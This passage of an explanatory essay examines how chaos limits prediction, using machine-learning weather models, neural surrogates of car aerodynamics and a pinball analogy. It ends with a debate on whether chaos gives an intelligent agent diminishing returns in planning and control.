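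A toy system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones provides clearer evidence, because the researchers could choose which variables to give the networks. Networks trained on only the slow variables at long intervals predicted them well but did not reproduce the rapid error growth. Networks of the same design trained on every variable at the shortest interval did reproduce it, but their errors on the slow variables were about seven times as large.

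Chen and colleagues compared four newer learned models with ECMWF's physical one, using forecasts from a single date in June 2021. In all four, errors spread from smaller to larger weather systems over time, as they should. But the researchers conclude that the models are poor at reproducing the rapid early growth of errors at small scales. The evidence is clearest for NeuralGCM, which combines learned and physical parts. At a scale of about 400 km, the other three models' errors started as large as they could get, so they could not have grown there.

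### Thirty-day forecasts made in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit. They started from ERA5's description of the atmosphere on a past date, ran a forecast and compared it with what had happened. They then calculated how changing each starting value would affect the error, adjusted the values to reduce it, and repeated this many times. They fitted two days of weather at first, then extended the period three days at a time.

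Across 732 starting times in 2020, these adjustments cut the ten-day forecast error by an average of 86%. For 61 of those times, Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting conditions to 32 days of weather, and forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns then stayed above the usual threshold for usefulness for 27.5 days. They take this as evidence that small-scale errors affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought. The adjusted starting conditions contain only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather they reproduce, so they cannot simply store that weather.

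However, the method works only if the weather it is supposed to predict is already known. After a pinball has bounced 20 times, someone with a record of its path could work out a very precise starting position that leads to the same bounces, but this would not help predict the next ball's path. To fit more than 14 days, Vonich and Hakim also had to switch from numbers with about seven significant digits to numbers with about 16, and no weather instrument is nearly that precise. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to find such starting conditions in advance.

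Some of the improvement also comes from compensating for GraphCast's faults. At four days, the adjusted conditions reduced GraphCast's error by 62%, but when Vonich and Hakim used them in Pangu-Weather, its error fell by only 21%. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which may explain some of the difference.

In a follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast to fit each period. This improved the forecasts about as much as changing the starting conditions had, so we can't tell from a good fit in hindsight whether the original error came from the measurements or the model. When the researchers accepted changes to the starting conditions only if they improved both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, the gap between the two models' average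 improvements fell from 64% to 10%. This may be a way to find real errors in the measurements, but it still requires knowing the weather that followed.

Large-scale weather may be predictable more than two weeks ahead, but nobody has yet made a 30-day forecast of this kind before the weather happened.

### Airflow around cars

Averages often remain predictable in a chaotic system even when the details are not. The air behind a moving car forms eddies that nobody can predict individually, but the average pressure on the car depends mainly on its shape. Engineers calculate this average pressure with simulations that take hours, and neural networks can learn to estimate it in seconds.

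In *AeroZoo*, Sharpe, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) estimated how accurate such a network could become. They trained a network called Transolver to predict the pressure on each car's surface, using existing simulations of about 500 variants of one car. An error of 0.04 is about 4% of the size of the pressures.

| Change | Effect on the error |
|---|---|
| 354 million parameters instead of 20 million | less than 3%, within the variation between repeat runs |
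| Four times the training compute | about 4% lower |
| Twice as many cars to learn from | about 12% lower |

The table shows results with 400 training cars, or with 200 doubled to 400. The lowest error was 0.0393. Sharpe and colleagues fitted a curve to the results for different numbers of cars and estimated that the error would level off at 0.0309 with unlimited cars (95% interval 0.0247 to 0.0365).

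Part of this floor comes from chaos in the simulations. Each one averages the pressure over only a few seconds of simulated time, so the result depends slightly on which eddies happened to form. A network that sees only the car's shape cannot predict this noise. The researchers estimated it with the formula

noise = *r*·√(2τ/T)

where *r* is the typical size of the pressure fluctuations relative to the pressure itself, τ is how long a fluctuation lasts, and T is the length of the average. With *r* at 0.156, τ at 0.014 seconds and T at about 2.4 seconds, the noise is 0.017. Independent errors add as squares, so this accounts for (0.017/0.0309)², or about 30%, of the squared floor. Given the uncertainty in τ, the share could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Longer simulations would lower the noise, but halving it takes four times as much simulated time.

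It is uncertain whether the error has a floor. When Sharpe and colleagues used only the results from 100 or more cars, a curve with no floor fitted better. With about 1,500 cars, the error would be 0.031 on that curve and about 0.035 on the curve with a floor, but the collection is too small to test which is right. However, two networks of different designs reached almost the same error as Transolver with 400 cars, which suggests a limit in the data.

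This near-plateau applies only to variants of one car in one setting. Sharpe and colleagues also built a much broader test, with 3,815 simulated flows around cars, aircraft, machine parts and other shapes, or through ducts. On this test, the best network's average error in air speed was about 8% of the incoming speed, roughly six times as large as the change from using a finer simulation grid. For types of enclosure or inlet arrangements that the network had not seen in training, its error was about four to eight times as large.

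### Prediction and control

Heninger and Johnson conclude that a chaotic system "offers diminishing returns to intelligence". They argue that a more intelligent agent cannot make much better plans without better predictions, but allow that the agent might still predict averages or find patterns that people have missed. They also suggest that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate, though they acknowledge that its role there is unsettled.

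Critics reply that an agent can often achieve its goal without a long forecast. It can measure again and correct errors before they grow, or it can avoid the chaotic part of the system. An upside-down pendulum normally falls over at the slightest disturbance, but vibrating its pivot up and down fast enough keeps it upright without any need to predict its motion.

Frequent corrections can stop errors from growing in the pinball example. Suppose a player could adjust the ball's path after every bounce and remove 90% of the error. Each bounce multiplies the error by five and each correction leaves a tenth of that, so the error halves each time. If each correction also adds a new error of 1 mm, the total settles at 2 mm, however long the game lasts. If the player removed only 70% of the error, it would grow by half with every bounce. A player whose corrections are quick and accurate enough therefore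 doesn't have to know where the ball will be 12 bounces later.

Heninger writes that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores many points and returns the ball to them. They mostly avoid the parts of the table where the ball bounces unpredictably. Heninger takes this as support for his view, because extra skill helps little there. But it also shows that the 12-bounce limit on prediction doesn't limit the score. A player who can reliably repeat the shot can keep scoring for as long as the machine and their concentration allow.

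I think the critics are right about pinball, but how widely their reply applies depends on what an agent can control. A pinball machine has flippers because its designers wanted players to influence the ball. Nobody has comparable control over the atmosphere, so an agent asked whether it will rain on a particular day five weeks from now can do no better than the limit on prediction allows. People who depend on the weather usually have other options. A farmer can plant a crop that survives both wet and dry weeks, and wait for a five-day forecast before deciding when to harvest.
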